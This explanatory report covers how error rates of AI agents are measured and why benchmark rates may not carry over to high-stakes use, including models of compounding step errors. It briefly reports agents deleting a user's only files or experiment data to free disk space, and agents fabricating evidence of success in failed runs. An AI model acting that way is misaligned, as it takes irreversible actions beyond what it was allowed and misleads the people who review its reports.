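# Error rates of large language models on multi-step technical tasks, and whether they carry over to high-stakes settings

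## What an error rate measures

A large language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from large amounts of text and uses them to produce new text, one small piece at a time. Well-known examples include OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Early tests mostly asked a model a single question and checked the answer. Companies and laboratories now also give models work such as repairing software, analysing biological data and settling customer refunds, which takes dozens or hundreds of steps, each depending on the ones before. To measure how well a model does this work, researchers run it on a set of tasks and publish its error rate, the share of tasks it got wrong.

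Researchers use "error rate" for at least four quantities, and the same agent, in the same week of testing, can have a rate of 2.5% by one of them and 40% by another. A hospital or bank that reads a published rate therefore has to find out which quantity the testers measured, and then whether the rate holds outside the test.

### From instruction to verdict

Django is a widely used toolkit for building websites in Python. Its login code once queried the user database even when nobody had supplied a username. The developers fixed this small flaw with two lines that made the function stop at once if the username or password was missing.

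The flaw is now a task in SWE-bench, a benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for deciding whether each attempt succeeded. *SWE-bench* (2023) drew 2,294 tasks from real bug reports in 12 Python projects, and the best model of the time, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them. By February 2026 the best score on a cleaned-up selection of 500 tasks had reached 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). In both versions, the model receives the text of the bug report and the project's code as it stood before the repair. It must then change the code without access to the tests that determine whether the attempt succeeded.

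A model by itself only produces text, so it needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, manages its memory and runs it in a loop. The model and scaffold together make an agent. On the Django task, an agent might search the project for the login function, read the file and insert two lines. It might then write and run a short script that tries to log in without a username, run the project's existing tests, read the output and submit. Each action, with the reasoning before it and the output after it, is a step, and the full record of the steps is the trajectory. Many trajectories are longer than this one. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 28 steps in the SWE-bench runs it studied.

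The grader is the method for deciding whether an attempt succeeded. SWE-bench uses a suite of tests, while other benchmarks use an answer key, another model or a human expert. Some of the SWE-bench tests failed on the old code and should pass if the repair works. Others already passed on the old code and check that the change broke nothing else. An attempt counts as solved only if every test passes. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) points out that a partial repair, a repair that damages another feature and an attempt that yields no usable code all count as the same failure under this rule.

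The resulting score depends on the scaffold as well as the model. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models in three scaffolds on the same 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. GPT-5 passed 34% of the tasks in one scaffold and 45% in another, while Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 19% in one and 40% in another. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may be less sensitive to this choice, but a published rate is still incomplete if it doesn't name the scaffold.

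### Four rates from the same runs

Suppose a company tries an agent on ten tasks and runs each task four times. Each of the 40 attempts takes 20 steps, for a total of 800 steps. The agent solves six of the tasks on all four attempts, two tasks on three attempts, one task on two attempts, and one task on none. Engineers read all the trajectories and find 32 wrong steps. They also find that in one attempt, which passed its tests, the agent deleted the only copy of a customer's files to free disk space.

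| Rate | What the engineers count | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step error rate | Wrong steps, out of all steps | 32 of 800 | 4% |
| Attempt failure rate | Attempts that the grader failed, out of all attempts | 8 of 40 | 20% |
| Unreliability rate | Tasks that the agent did not solve every time, out of all tasks | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Harm rate | Attempts that did serious damage, out of all attempts | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |

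All four figures are correct, and a sales brochure could truthfully print any of them as "the error rate".

Measuring a step error rate requires judging individual steps, which is easy in a puzzle whose correct moves are known. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, and estimated the rate by giving models a random sample of moves, each from a position in which all earlier moves were correct. Judging steps is harder in real work. Rahman and colleagues called a step wrong if it committed the agent to something, was mistaken on the evidence available at that moment, and took the task off any path that could still solve it. In software work, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. Some of that difference may come from hard tasks, where wrong steps cluster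 even if one doesn't cause the next. Still, a rate measured from positions with no earlier errors, as in the Hanoi puzzle, can be accurate for an agent that has made no mistakes and much too low for one that has.

An agent can make errors and still complete its task. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error. A task can also fail after very few wrong decisions. In one run they describe, a command at step 2 that should have moved the agent into a project's folder failed without any message. The agent then built an entire website in the wrong place, and the first visible sign of trouble came at step 23. That run could count as one error or twenty, depending on the labelling rule, so step error rates from different studies are hard to compare.

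Most benchmark tables report the attempt failure rate, usually expressed as pass@1, the chance that a single attempt at a task succeeds, averaged over the tasks. The invented agent has a pass@1 of 80%. Some research groups convert such results into a time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes at a stated rate. Pass@1 does not show how failures are distributed across tasks. An agent that always fails on the same fifth of the tasks has the same score as one that fails at random one time in five, but users can learn which tasks to avoid only with the first agent.

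Researchers measure reliability with pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. The unreliability rate is 100% minus pass^k. Pass^k can be much lower than pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, even for current models on easy material. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on simple questions, with no tools and no scaffold. GPT-6.2 Astra had a pass@1 of 97.8% and scored 92.4% on a stricter measure, which required four correct answers to each of four variants of a question. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91.2% to 63.0%, which widened the gap between the two models from 6.6 points to 29.4.

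The main measure in *SABER* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, is a harm rate, the share of runs with any safety violation. Harm and failure only partly overlap. In the invented example, the agent did damage in an attempt that the grader passed, and Rahman and colleagues describe a real case of this. An agent that had run out of disk space cleared the largest directory it could find, which erased the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark scored the run as solved. Across 2,518 runs, their audit flagged 65 unsafe actions, three-quarters of them irreversible. The count is rough because the two AI judges in the audit disagreed over harm more than over anything else, but the pass rates could not have revealed any of the cases in solved runs.

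### How certain and how severe

A benchmark contains a sample of tasks from a much larger pool, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. A confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range. Suppose an agent attempts each of ten tasks once and passes eight. Its score is 80%, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 94%. If the testers repeated this many times with fresh tasks from the same pool and calculated an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true rate. If the agent passed 400 of 500 tasks, its score would still be 80%, but the interval would narrow to about 76% to 83%. Kelly and colleagues report 97.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, with a margin of 1.5 points either way. Using results from 22 models on three benchmarks, NIST, the US standards institute, has tested a statistical method that in many cases quantifies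 this uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

An interval of this kind accounts only for random variation from sampling. It does not widen if the grader rejects correct repairs or if users' tasks come from a different pool.

It also concerns only how often a system fails, and not how badly. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) objects that pass-or-fail scoring puts the deletion of a company's live database on a level with a misspelt command. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow a remedy from safety engineering and treat risk as a product:

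risk = (probability of a violation) × (average severity, given a violation)

They set severity at 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a grave one. The formula separates frequency from severity but does not settle how to weigh them. An agent that commits a minor violation in 10% of its attempts has a risk of 0.025. So does an agent that commits a grave one in 2.5% of its attempts, though few bank managers would consider the two equally bad. The scale also treats a grave violation as only four times as bad as a minor one. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score for a related reason. An average would conceal an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and catastrophically the other 1%.

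### When a rate carries over

The severity of an error matters most in high-stakes settings, where one failure can cause serious injury, loss of liberty, large financial loss or irreversible damage. Researchers usually measure error rates on benchmarks rather than in these settings, and a failed attempt on a benchmark wastes only a little computing time. How well the benchmark rate predicts the rate in high-stakes use depends on whether several conditions stay the same.

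An error rate carries over to a new setting only if the tasks are of the same kind. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes the standard inference in machine learning, from a score to the expected error on randomly drawn unseen cases, and stresses that this inference needs supporting assumptions. Bug reports from 12 public Python projects, for example, are not a random sample of the problems in a bank's private code. The model version, scaffold, tools and permissions also have to match, because a change of scaffold has doubled some scores.

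An error rate also depends on the standard of success, which is easier to overlook. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* mentions a flight-booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The grader marked the attempt as a failure, and an airline might well agree, although the customer got a better result than the task's designers had planned for.

Human checking can make the error rate in use lower than the benchmark rate, because a reviewer catches some errors before they take effect. The number caught depends on how visible the errors are. The final step looked correct in 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs that Rahman and colleagues examined, and Zhao and colleagues found made-up evidence of success in 26% of failed runs. A reviewer who reads only the agent's closing report would approve many of these failed runs.

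Finally, the severity of an error determines which rate a user needs, though it does not affect how often errors happen. Pass@1 may be enough when a mistake wastes ten minutes, but when a mistake empties an account, the user needs the harm rate, which most benchmark results do not include.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, distinguishes the model's answers on a benchmark, the output of a product built on the model, the work after human review, and the consequences once people act on it. Even if there are sound studies of each, results for one may not support conclusions about another, because the studies may cover different systems, cases or periods. Reynolds's example is legal research, where vendors advertised their tools as free of hallucinations (invented statements) based on how they had built them. A later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17%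 of queries.

Reynolds does not require a benchmark to match deployment exactly, which no benchmark could do. Support for a particular inference comes in degrees, and a difference between test and use matters when there is reason to think it changes the result. Readers can fairly demand that these differences be disclosed. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) asks researchers to state the intended interpretation of a score, the population, the test procedure and the decision the score is meant to inform.

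OpenAI says in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that its evaluations inform its decisions about deployment and safety. In the same document, it estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark it had recommended to other developers, are broken, and it withdraws the recommendation. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST expects well-run benchmark tests to guide what organisations buy and install, but acknowledges that such tests cannot meet every aim of evaluation.

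How much error a user can accept depends on supervision. As Rabanser and colleagues observe, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone. They propose that organisations require minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves a closed trial, much as an aircraft system needs certification before it enters service. The US aviation regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and even 40,000 attempts would be too few to show that a system meets it.

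## Mathematical models of how step errors become task failures

Researchers use mathematical models to predict how often a long task will fail from how often its steps go wrong, because no laboratory can run an agent for a billion hours and few can test one at every task length users might want. The simplest model multiplies together the probabilities that each step succeeds, and most of the disagreement is about when this is valid.

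### The product rule

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p. Suppose also that an error at one step has no bearing on errors at other steps, and that one wrong step ruins the task. The chance of getting two steps right is then p × p, and for n steps:

success = p^n

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time, compared with about 90% for an agent that is 99.9% accurate per step. Over 1,000 steps, the more accurate agent succeeds about 37% of the time and the other about four times in 100,000. To complete 100-step tasks 99% of the time, an agent can make only about one error in 10,000 steps.

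The rule comes from missile engineering. Høyland and Rausand (1994) report in *A brief history of reliability* that Germany's first ten V-1 missiles all failed, although the builders had taken care to use high-quality parts. Robert Lusser, a mathematician consulting on the project, worked out that if a system needs every component to function, its reliability is the product of the components' reliabilities, which engineers now call Lusser's law.

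Yann LeCun, for many years the chief AI scientist at Meta, applied the same arithmetic to language models. These models are autoregressive, meaning they produce each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. If every token has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. This probability approaches zero as answers get longer, however small e is. He concluded that such models "are doomed", and PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he was still saying so in September 2025.

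Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the argument's algebra but notes that it assumes a constant error rate, independent errors, and no recovery from mistakes. Under these assumptions, a per-token error rate e of 1% would put an error in half of all answers by about token 70 (ln 2 / e), yet models routinely write much longer correct answers. A model that solves a problem nine times in ten with 10,000 tokens of reasoning would need an error rate of about one token in 100,000, unless it recovers from many of its errors. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that LeCun acknowledged in a 2024 interview that independence is a strong assumption. The online discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* includes the reply that a model can write down a wrong answer while reasoning and then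 correct it.

### A constant hazard rate

Real tasks seldom divide into equal, countable steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, instead measured a task by the time a skilled person would need for it. The paper assumes a constant hazard rate, so an agent that has not yet failed is as likely to fail in the sixtieth minute as in the first.

The formula follows from the product rule. Cut a task of length t into slices of length d, and let the chance of failure in each slice be λd. Success is then (1 − λd)^(t/d), which approaches exp(−λt) as the slices get thinner. If h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, λ must equal ln 2 / h, and so:

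S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Ord calls h the agent's half-life, by analogy with radioactive decay. Setting S(t) equal to s and solving for t gives t = h × log₂(1/s), the length of the longest task that the agent completes with probability s. The table applies this formula to an agent with a half-life of ten hours.

| Required success rate | Longest task, as a fraction of h | If h is ten hours |
|---|---|---|
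| 50% | 1 | 10 hours |
| 80% | 0.32 | 3 hours 13 minutes |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 8.7 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 52 seconds |

So an agent that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person ten hours reaches 99.9% only on tasks that take a person less than a minute. Each additional nine of reliability divides the task length by ten. If horizons double at a steady pace, the 99% horizon reaches a given length about six doublings after the 50% horizon does. Ord estimated that delay at roughly four years, using the seven-month doubling time of early 2025, and faster doubling shortens it proportionally.

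The formula also implies that doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing each day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

Ord compared the constant-hazard curve with results for six agents from the research organisation METR. It fitted about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more adjustable parameter, but Ord ran no formal test of the fit. The one visible discrepancy was that agents did worse on short tasks than their half-lives implied. A constant hazard makes the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

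### Repair

An agent that runs tests on its own work can find a mistake and undo it. If it repairs a fraction r of its errors before they do any harm, the effective error rate per step is e(1 − r), and

success = (1 − e(1 − r))^n

If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps (e = 1%) and repairs 90% of those errors (r = 90%), its effective error rate is 0.1%, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Success still declines exponentially with the number of steps, but the half-life increases from 69 steps to 693. A success curve therefore cannot show whether an agent makes few errors or makes many and repairs them. The difference matters outside the test, because a hospital's records system may not provide the quick, clear feedback that the agent relied on to find its mistakes.

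Agents may also notice an error long after making it. Miranda suggests a process with two states, on track and off track. At each step, an agent on track strays with probability e, and an agent off track returns with probability c. The chance of being on track after n steps is

c/(e + c) + [e/(e + c)] × (1 − e − c)^n

With e = 1% and c = 9%, this comes to 90% after 100 steps, almost the same as under immediate repair. After 1,000 steps it is still 90%, while the formula for immediate repair gives 37%. The success rate levels off because the formula treats every error as reversible. That may be reasonable for an essay or a proof, which the agent can rewrite until it submits, but not for a payment or a deleted file. If even a small share of errors is irreversible, the success rate continues to fall towards zero, at a speed that depends only on those errors.

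Repair can also be part of the scaffold. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, whose puzzle of disks and pegs came up earlier, describes a system that asked for each move repeatedly until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. In the worst case, where all the wrong answers agree, the right one wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

If p is 99%, a lead of three votes leaves about one error per million steps, so a million-step run has a 36% chance of finishing without an error. A lead of four votes raises that chance to 99%. The actual system completed more than a million steps without an error.

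The calculation assumes that votes are independent and that the right answer is the most likely one at every step. The system discarded malformed answers because they tended to accompany errors that several votes might share. But if the model is right only 40% of the time at some step, requiring a lead of four votes selects the right answer only 16% of the time, which is worse than not voting. One such step among a million would probably make the run fail, while barely changing the average step error rate.

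### Tasks of unequal difficulty

The average step error rate is also misleading when error rates differ between tasks, not just within them. Suppose an agent never errs on half of its tasks and errs on 2% of steps in the other half. Its average step error rate is 1%, the same as in the first example. Over 100 steps, it completes all of the easy tasks and 13% of the hard ones, for an average of 57%, while the product rule with a 1% error rate predicts 37%. Over 1,000 steps, it still completes half of its tasks, while the product rule predicts almost none.

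The agent's hazard is constant on every task, but the average hazard across surviving runs declines slowly because the hard tasks fail early, leaving mostly easy ones. An observer who saw only the average would wrongly conclude that the agent becomes more careful as it goes.

Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. By February 2026, Ord had nevertheless abandoned the constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a reanalysis of METR's data with a Weibull curve. This curve has an extra shape parameter, which is 1 for a constant hazard and below 1 for a falling one. The estimates clustered around 0.6 for AI agents and were about 0.37 for humans. With a shape of 0.6, the agent with the ten-hour half-life reaches 99% success only on tasks of about 31 seconds, compared with 8.7 minutes under a constant hazard. METR's own type of curve fits the data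 slightly better and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long as the Weibull's. Ord therefore calls such horizons "deeply uncertain".

Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the reanalysis cannot support the claim of a falling hazard. Any Weibull curve with a shape below 1 could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard, or even from tasks on which the hazard rises. More data of the same sort could not distinguish these explanations, because they produce exactly the same curve.

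Repeated runs help show whether the hazard changes during a task. If a task of length t has a constant hazard λ, two runs of it both succeed with probability exp(−λt) × exp(−λt) = exp(−2λt), which is also the chance of completing one task of length 2t with the same hazard. The equality also holds on average across easy and hard tasks, provided that long tasks have the same mix of hazards as short ones. If the hazard is constant within each task, pass^2 (the rate at which two runs both succeed) on one-hour tasks should therefore equal pass@1 (the single-run success rate) on two-hour tasks. A higher pass^2 suggests that the hazard rises during a task, and a lower one suggests that it falls.

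Zhao applied this idea to METR's records and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard in any version of the main analysis. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, which included o3 and GPT-5, the evidence favoured a rising hazard.

Even that result assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a task that lasts only an hour. Zhao tested this assumption on chains of simple arithmetic with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The model got the first 24 steps right in 87% of runs when they were the whole task, but in 72% when the same steps began a 48-step task. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Real software tasks may not behave like this, but a benchmark that records only final outcomes usually can't show whether they do, because the outcomes look the same whether longer tasks have harder early steps or the hazard rises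 as the work proceeds.

### Errors that lead to further errors

In the software runs that Rahman and colleagues audited, agents went wrong far more often after a wrong step than after a correct one. If the first wrong step already ruins the task, this pattern does not make long tasks fail faster than the product rule predicts, because later errors cannot make the result worse. For example, if 3% of steps go wrong after a correct one, the chance of success over n steps is 0.97^n, whether the error rate after a wrong step is 4% or 40%.

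Contagion of this kind (researchers call it self-conditioning when a model's own mistakes prompt more of them) matters for agents that survive some of their errors. Take again the agent with a 1% error rate that repairs 90% of its errors. Now let every error, even a repaired one, leave something misleading in the record that adds another percentage point to the error rate for the rest of the run. Success over n steps is then approximately

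1 / (0.9 + 0.1 × exp(0.01n))

With contagion, the success rate is 85% over 100 steps, compared with 90% without it. The gap widens on longer tasks, to 34% compared with 74% over 300 steps and 6% compared with 61% over 500. A test of only 100 steps would show little of this effect.

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *How Focused Are LLMs?*, found an even sharper fall in tasks where no error is allowed. They asked five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to shift letters along the alphabet, add integers or multiply strings of symbols from quantum mechanics, without tools. Accuracy stayed near 100% on short sequences and then collapsed, typically somewhere between 10 and 100 symbols. Their formula for a sequence of length N is

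accuracy = exp(−β₀ × α^(N−1) × N)

Here β₀ is the basic error rate and α measures how quickly it grows with length. If α is 1, the formula reduces to ordinary exponential decay. With β₀ = 0.0005 and α = 1.03, accuracy is 99% at length 10, 90% at 50, 39% at 100 and practically zero at 200.

Since a single error counts as failure here, the cause of the collapse must build up while the output is still correct, rather than spread from earlier mistakes. Hou and colleagues propose that every symbol already written, right or wrong, has a small random influence on the next, and that these influences add up. They borrow the mathematics from the physics of disordered magnets. The fit supports the shape of the curve but is only indirect evidence about what happens inside the models.

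### Noise that crosses a threshold

*A model of errors in transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) derives a similar collapse from attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. In a long addition, each step requires only two digits and a carry. If the model also gives a little weight to irrelevant digits, their combined effect grows with the number of digits.

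They begin by imagining a model that does the task perfectly, and assume that the real one behaves like a slightly distorted copy of it. The distortion shifts the model's internal result away from the right token, and the model makes a mistake once the shift exceeds a threshold. The largest shift in a run has q independent components. Each of these follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a spread that grows in proportion to the task's length c. The accuracy a is the chance that even the largest shift stays under the threshold:

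a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here γ and Γ are the incomplete and ordinary gamma functions, r is now a noise rate unrelated to repair, and q is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. For q = 2, the formula simplifies to 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). With r = 0.0001, a value typical of several of the fits, accuracy is 98% at length c = 50, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200.

On very long tasks, accuracy falls as c^(−q). The exponent is given as −2q in the paper's main text, but the derivation in its appendix yields −q. With q = 2, doubling the length of an already long task divides the success rate by four. Under the product rule, the same doubling would square the success rate, so 1% would become 0.01%.

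Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on three models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, using about 200,000 prompts. The eight tasks included list reversal, multiplication, and a version of the disk puzzle with the solution method in the prompt. They report that the product rule fitted badly and that their formula fitted well almost everywhere. It somewhat overestimated Flash's accuracy at reversing short lists, and it failed completely for Pro on plain addition. They suspected that Pro switched between methods of adding as the numbers got longer. When they prescribed one method, Pro's results matched the formula.

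The interpretation of the model is less certain than its fit. On one chained calculation, q came out at 13.9 for Flash, 2.8 for DeepSeek and 1.0 for Pro, although the same wrong digits were available to all three. A version in which the spread grows with the square root of length fitted about equally well. An experiment with multiplication gives better support for the role of attention. Raju and Netrapalli had Flash label every digit with its place in the number, so that it could find the relevant ones more easily. Flash then outperformed Pro, which was given an ordinary prompt, even though labelling adds steps and, under the product rule, every added step is another chance to fail.

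All of this concerns repetitive work on a few symbols, which a model could do by writing a short program. It is unknown whether the formula applies to an agent that repairs software.

### Telling the models apart

The next table compares the worked examples. The step error rate is 1% in every row except the last, where q = 2, r = 0.0001, and each unit of length counts as a step.

| Model | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | What it predicts that the others do not |
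|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product rule | 90% | 37% | under 0.1% | The failure rate per step stays the same throughout a run, even if the agent has no chance to check its work |
| Immediate repair of 90% of errors | 99% | 90% | 37% | Taking away the agent's means of checking makes failures per step ten times as common |
| Late repair, with no error final | 93% | 90% | 90% | Success levels off above zero on every task, including hard ones |
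| Unequal difficulty | 91% | 57% | 50% | Repeated runs succeed and fail on the same tasks |
| Contagion, with 90% repair | 99% | 85% | under 0.1% | An error planted in the record raises the later error rate, even after repair |
| Noise and a threshold | 100% | 63% | 1% | Accuracy is nearly perfect at first, drops steeply, then tails off as a power of length |

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) fitted three shapes of success curve to 10,664 trajectories, covering 36 combinations of model and task. The product rule's shape fit best in 28 of them. In the other eight, strong models stayed almost perfect up to a critical length, and then their success rate dropped. The third shape was a straight line, so the comparison did not test a mixture of easy and hard tasks or the formula of Raju and Netrapalli. It also could not distinguish a low error rate from frequent repair, because both produce the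 same shape.

For that, experimenters have to intervene in a run by planting an error, deleting one from the record, or removing the agent's tests, and then watch what happens at the next step.

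## Controlled experiments on long chains of simple steps

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested models on a task so simple that even a small model can do one step almost perfectly. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn they supplied a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. If the first two words are "apple" (40) and "chair" (−15), the correct totals are 40 and 25.

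Long tasks normally also test whether a model can work out a plan and knows enough to follow it. Here the words provide the plan and the dictionary provides all the knowledge needed, so the task tests only execution, which means carrying out steps that someone else has chosen.

### A running total

Seven open models, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), first did the task without reasoning before their answers. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant error rate of 1% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half of the runs to contain a mistake. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones, although the task requires no knowledge that a small model lacks.

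The error rate per turn therefore rose as the runs went on, possibly because the conversation was getting longer or because it now contained the model's own mistakes. To separate these two explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with invented ones, a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only the change from the previous total, so that an old mistake did not count twice.

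When the invented record contained no errors, any loss of accuracy had to come from length. Small models did lose accuracy, but three very large ones (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) stayed almost perfect. As the share of planted errors grew, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, even for the very large models. This further drop is the direct evidence for self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues suggest that it happens because models are trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a page of wrong sums is most likely to continue with another wrong sum.

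Since a run counts as failed at its first mistake, self-conditioning cannot explain why so many runs had failed by turn 15.

Reasoning before each answer removed the effect of earlier errors. Qwen3 models trained to reason were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the record contained only wrong answers or only correct ones. This could be because their training rewards correct answers instead of likely text, or because the software deletes earlier reasoning from the record. Other remedies helped less. When Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck their totals, some improved at first, but the checks soon filled the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), and reasoning models made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Hiding all but the latest turns helped a good deal because the latest total contains everything the model needs for this task, which is true of few real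 jobs.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could add up in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add no more than six. Among reasoning models, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would make about one error per 10,000 additions and Gemini 2.5 Pro about one per 540. DeepSeek-V3 dates from the end of 2024 and the other models from 2025.

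### The puzzle dispute

Sinha and colleagues hoped their experiment would settle an argument about what such failures mean. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) had tested models on puzzles, including the Towers of Hanoi, that can be made larger by adding disks, checkers or blocks. They compared models that reason at length with otherwise similar models that do not, such as DeepSeek's R1 and V3. The non-reasoning models did as well or better on small puzzles and used less text, while the reasoning models did better on medium ones. On large puzzles the accuracy of both fell to zero, and Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning only delays a collapse caused by "fundamental limitations".

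Models of that time usually solved the Towers of Hanoi with five or six disks, then failed completely on larger puzzles. A puzzle with D disks takes at least 2^D − 1 moves, so each added disk roughly doubles the minimum number of moves. A model that gets 1% of moves wrong, and never corrects itself, would solve 53% of six-disk puzzles, 28% with seven disks, 8% with eight and under 1% with nine. A constant error rate per move is therefore enough to produce what looks like a collapse when success is plotted against the number of disks.

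*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply that Claude Opus mostly wrote, raises other objections. The test required models to write out long solutions, and some indicated that they were running out of room. Some of the puzzles had no solution, yet the grader counted them as failures. The length of a solution is also a poor measure of its difficulty, since a long one may consist of easy moves. The reply recommends accepting answers in other forms, so that a model can show it understands a method without writing out every move.

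The objection that some puzzles were impossible is decisive for those puzzles, but every Towers of Hanoi puzzle has a solution. Output limits matter for the largest towers but hardly explain failures with seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. Sinha and colleagues give a better explanation, which is that the models had a plan but failed to execute it. This seems evident because the models followed the correct method for many moves before they made a mistake. The diagnosis doesn't make the output more useful to someone who needs all 255 moves, but it does suggest a remedy.

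### A million moves without an error

If long replies fail through slips in execution, asking for less in each reply should help. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* describes the extreme case, a separate call to the model for each of the 1,048,575 moves needed to solve a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi.

Every call went to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length, and contained the rules, the previous move, the position of every disk and a fixed strategy. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it should make the only legal move that does not involve the smallest disk. The model replied with a move and the resulting position, which the software copied into the next call. Since the model saw only the last move, no record of mistakes could build up. Hou and colleagues had also argued that dividing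 work among several calls helps by resetting accumulated errors.

Before the full run, the researchers tested several models on random moves. GPT-4.1 mini did the same 10,000 moves twice and got no move wrong both times, which suggested that its errors were mostly random and that voting would remove them. The researchers calculated that a lead of three votes would be enough, so the software began by requesting three answers for each move.

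It also discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Short answers were wrong about once in 1,000 times, but answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about once in ten. In one of these, the model decided it could move a disk underneath another, listed three legal moves where the strategy should leave only one, and repeated the same reasoning until it ran out of tokens. Long answers were too rare to affect the average error rate much. Discarding long or badly formatted answers mainly reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

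In the successful run, one move took 18 rounds of voting. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but in the published examples of wrong votes, the model mistook the first disk in a list for the top one. So it tried to put disk 13 on disk 14, which had ten smaller disks on it. Several votes contained this error, and the correct move gained a lead only slowly.

Three votes per move meant more than three million calls, and the few moves that needed extra votes added little to the cost. The researchers estimated that GPT-4.1 mini cost thousands of dollars less than the other commercial models they considered. The cost grows only slightly faster than the number of moves, as long as each call handles one move. If a model with a 1% error rate had to produce 1,000 moves per call, it would get a whole batch right about once in 23,000 attempts, and on the paper's formula the total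 cost would rise more than ten-thousandfold.

The experiment is also relevant to the puzzle dispute because the error rate per move stayed about the same as the researchers added disks. The researchers gave the models a strategy, but it was the one the models most often proposed when asked.

Little ordinary work meets the conditions of this experiment. The researchers knew the steps in advance, and a few lines of text described the whole state of the puzzle. Each step had one right answer, written in one way, so a program could count votes by exact comparison. The researchers also had the correct answer to every move, so they could measure the error rate before paying for the full run. Someone preparing a company's accounts must first work out what the steps are, and two good answers may differ in wording. Knowing the steps in advance is the most demanding of these conditions, and the paper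 reports a first attempt to relax it. In a second system, models proposed ways of dividing up a multiplication and voted on the proposals. This system multiplied five-digit numbers without error and got about 95% of six-digit multiplications right.

### Twenty edits to a document

Office documents rarely come with a correct version to check edits against, but many edits can be reversed, and reversing one should restore the original document. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) built a benchmark on this idea in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. In one case, a model had to split a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense and then, in a fresh session, merge them back into one ledger in date order. Each run consisted of ten such round trips, or 20 edits.

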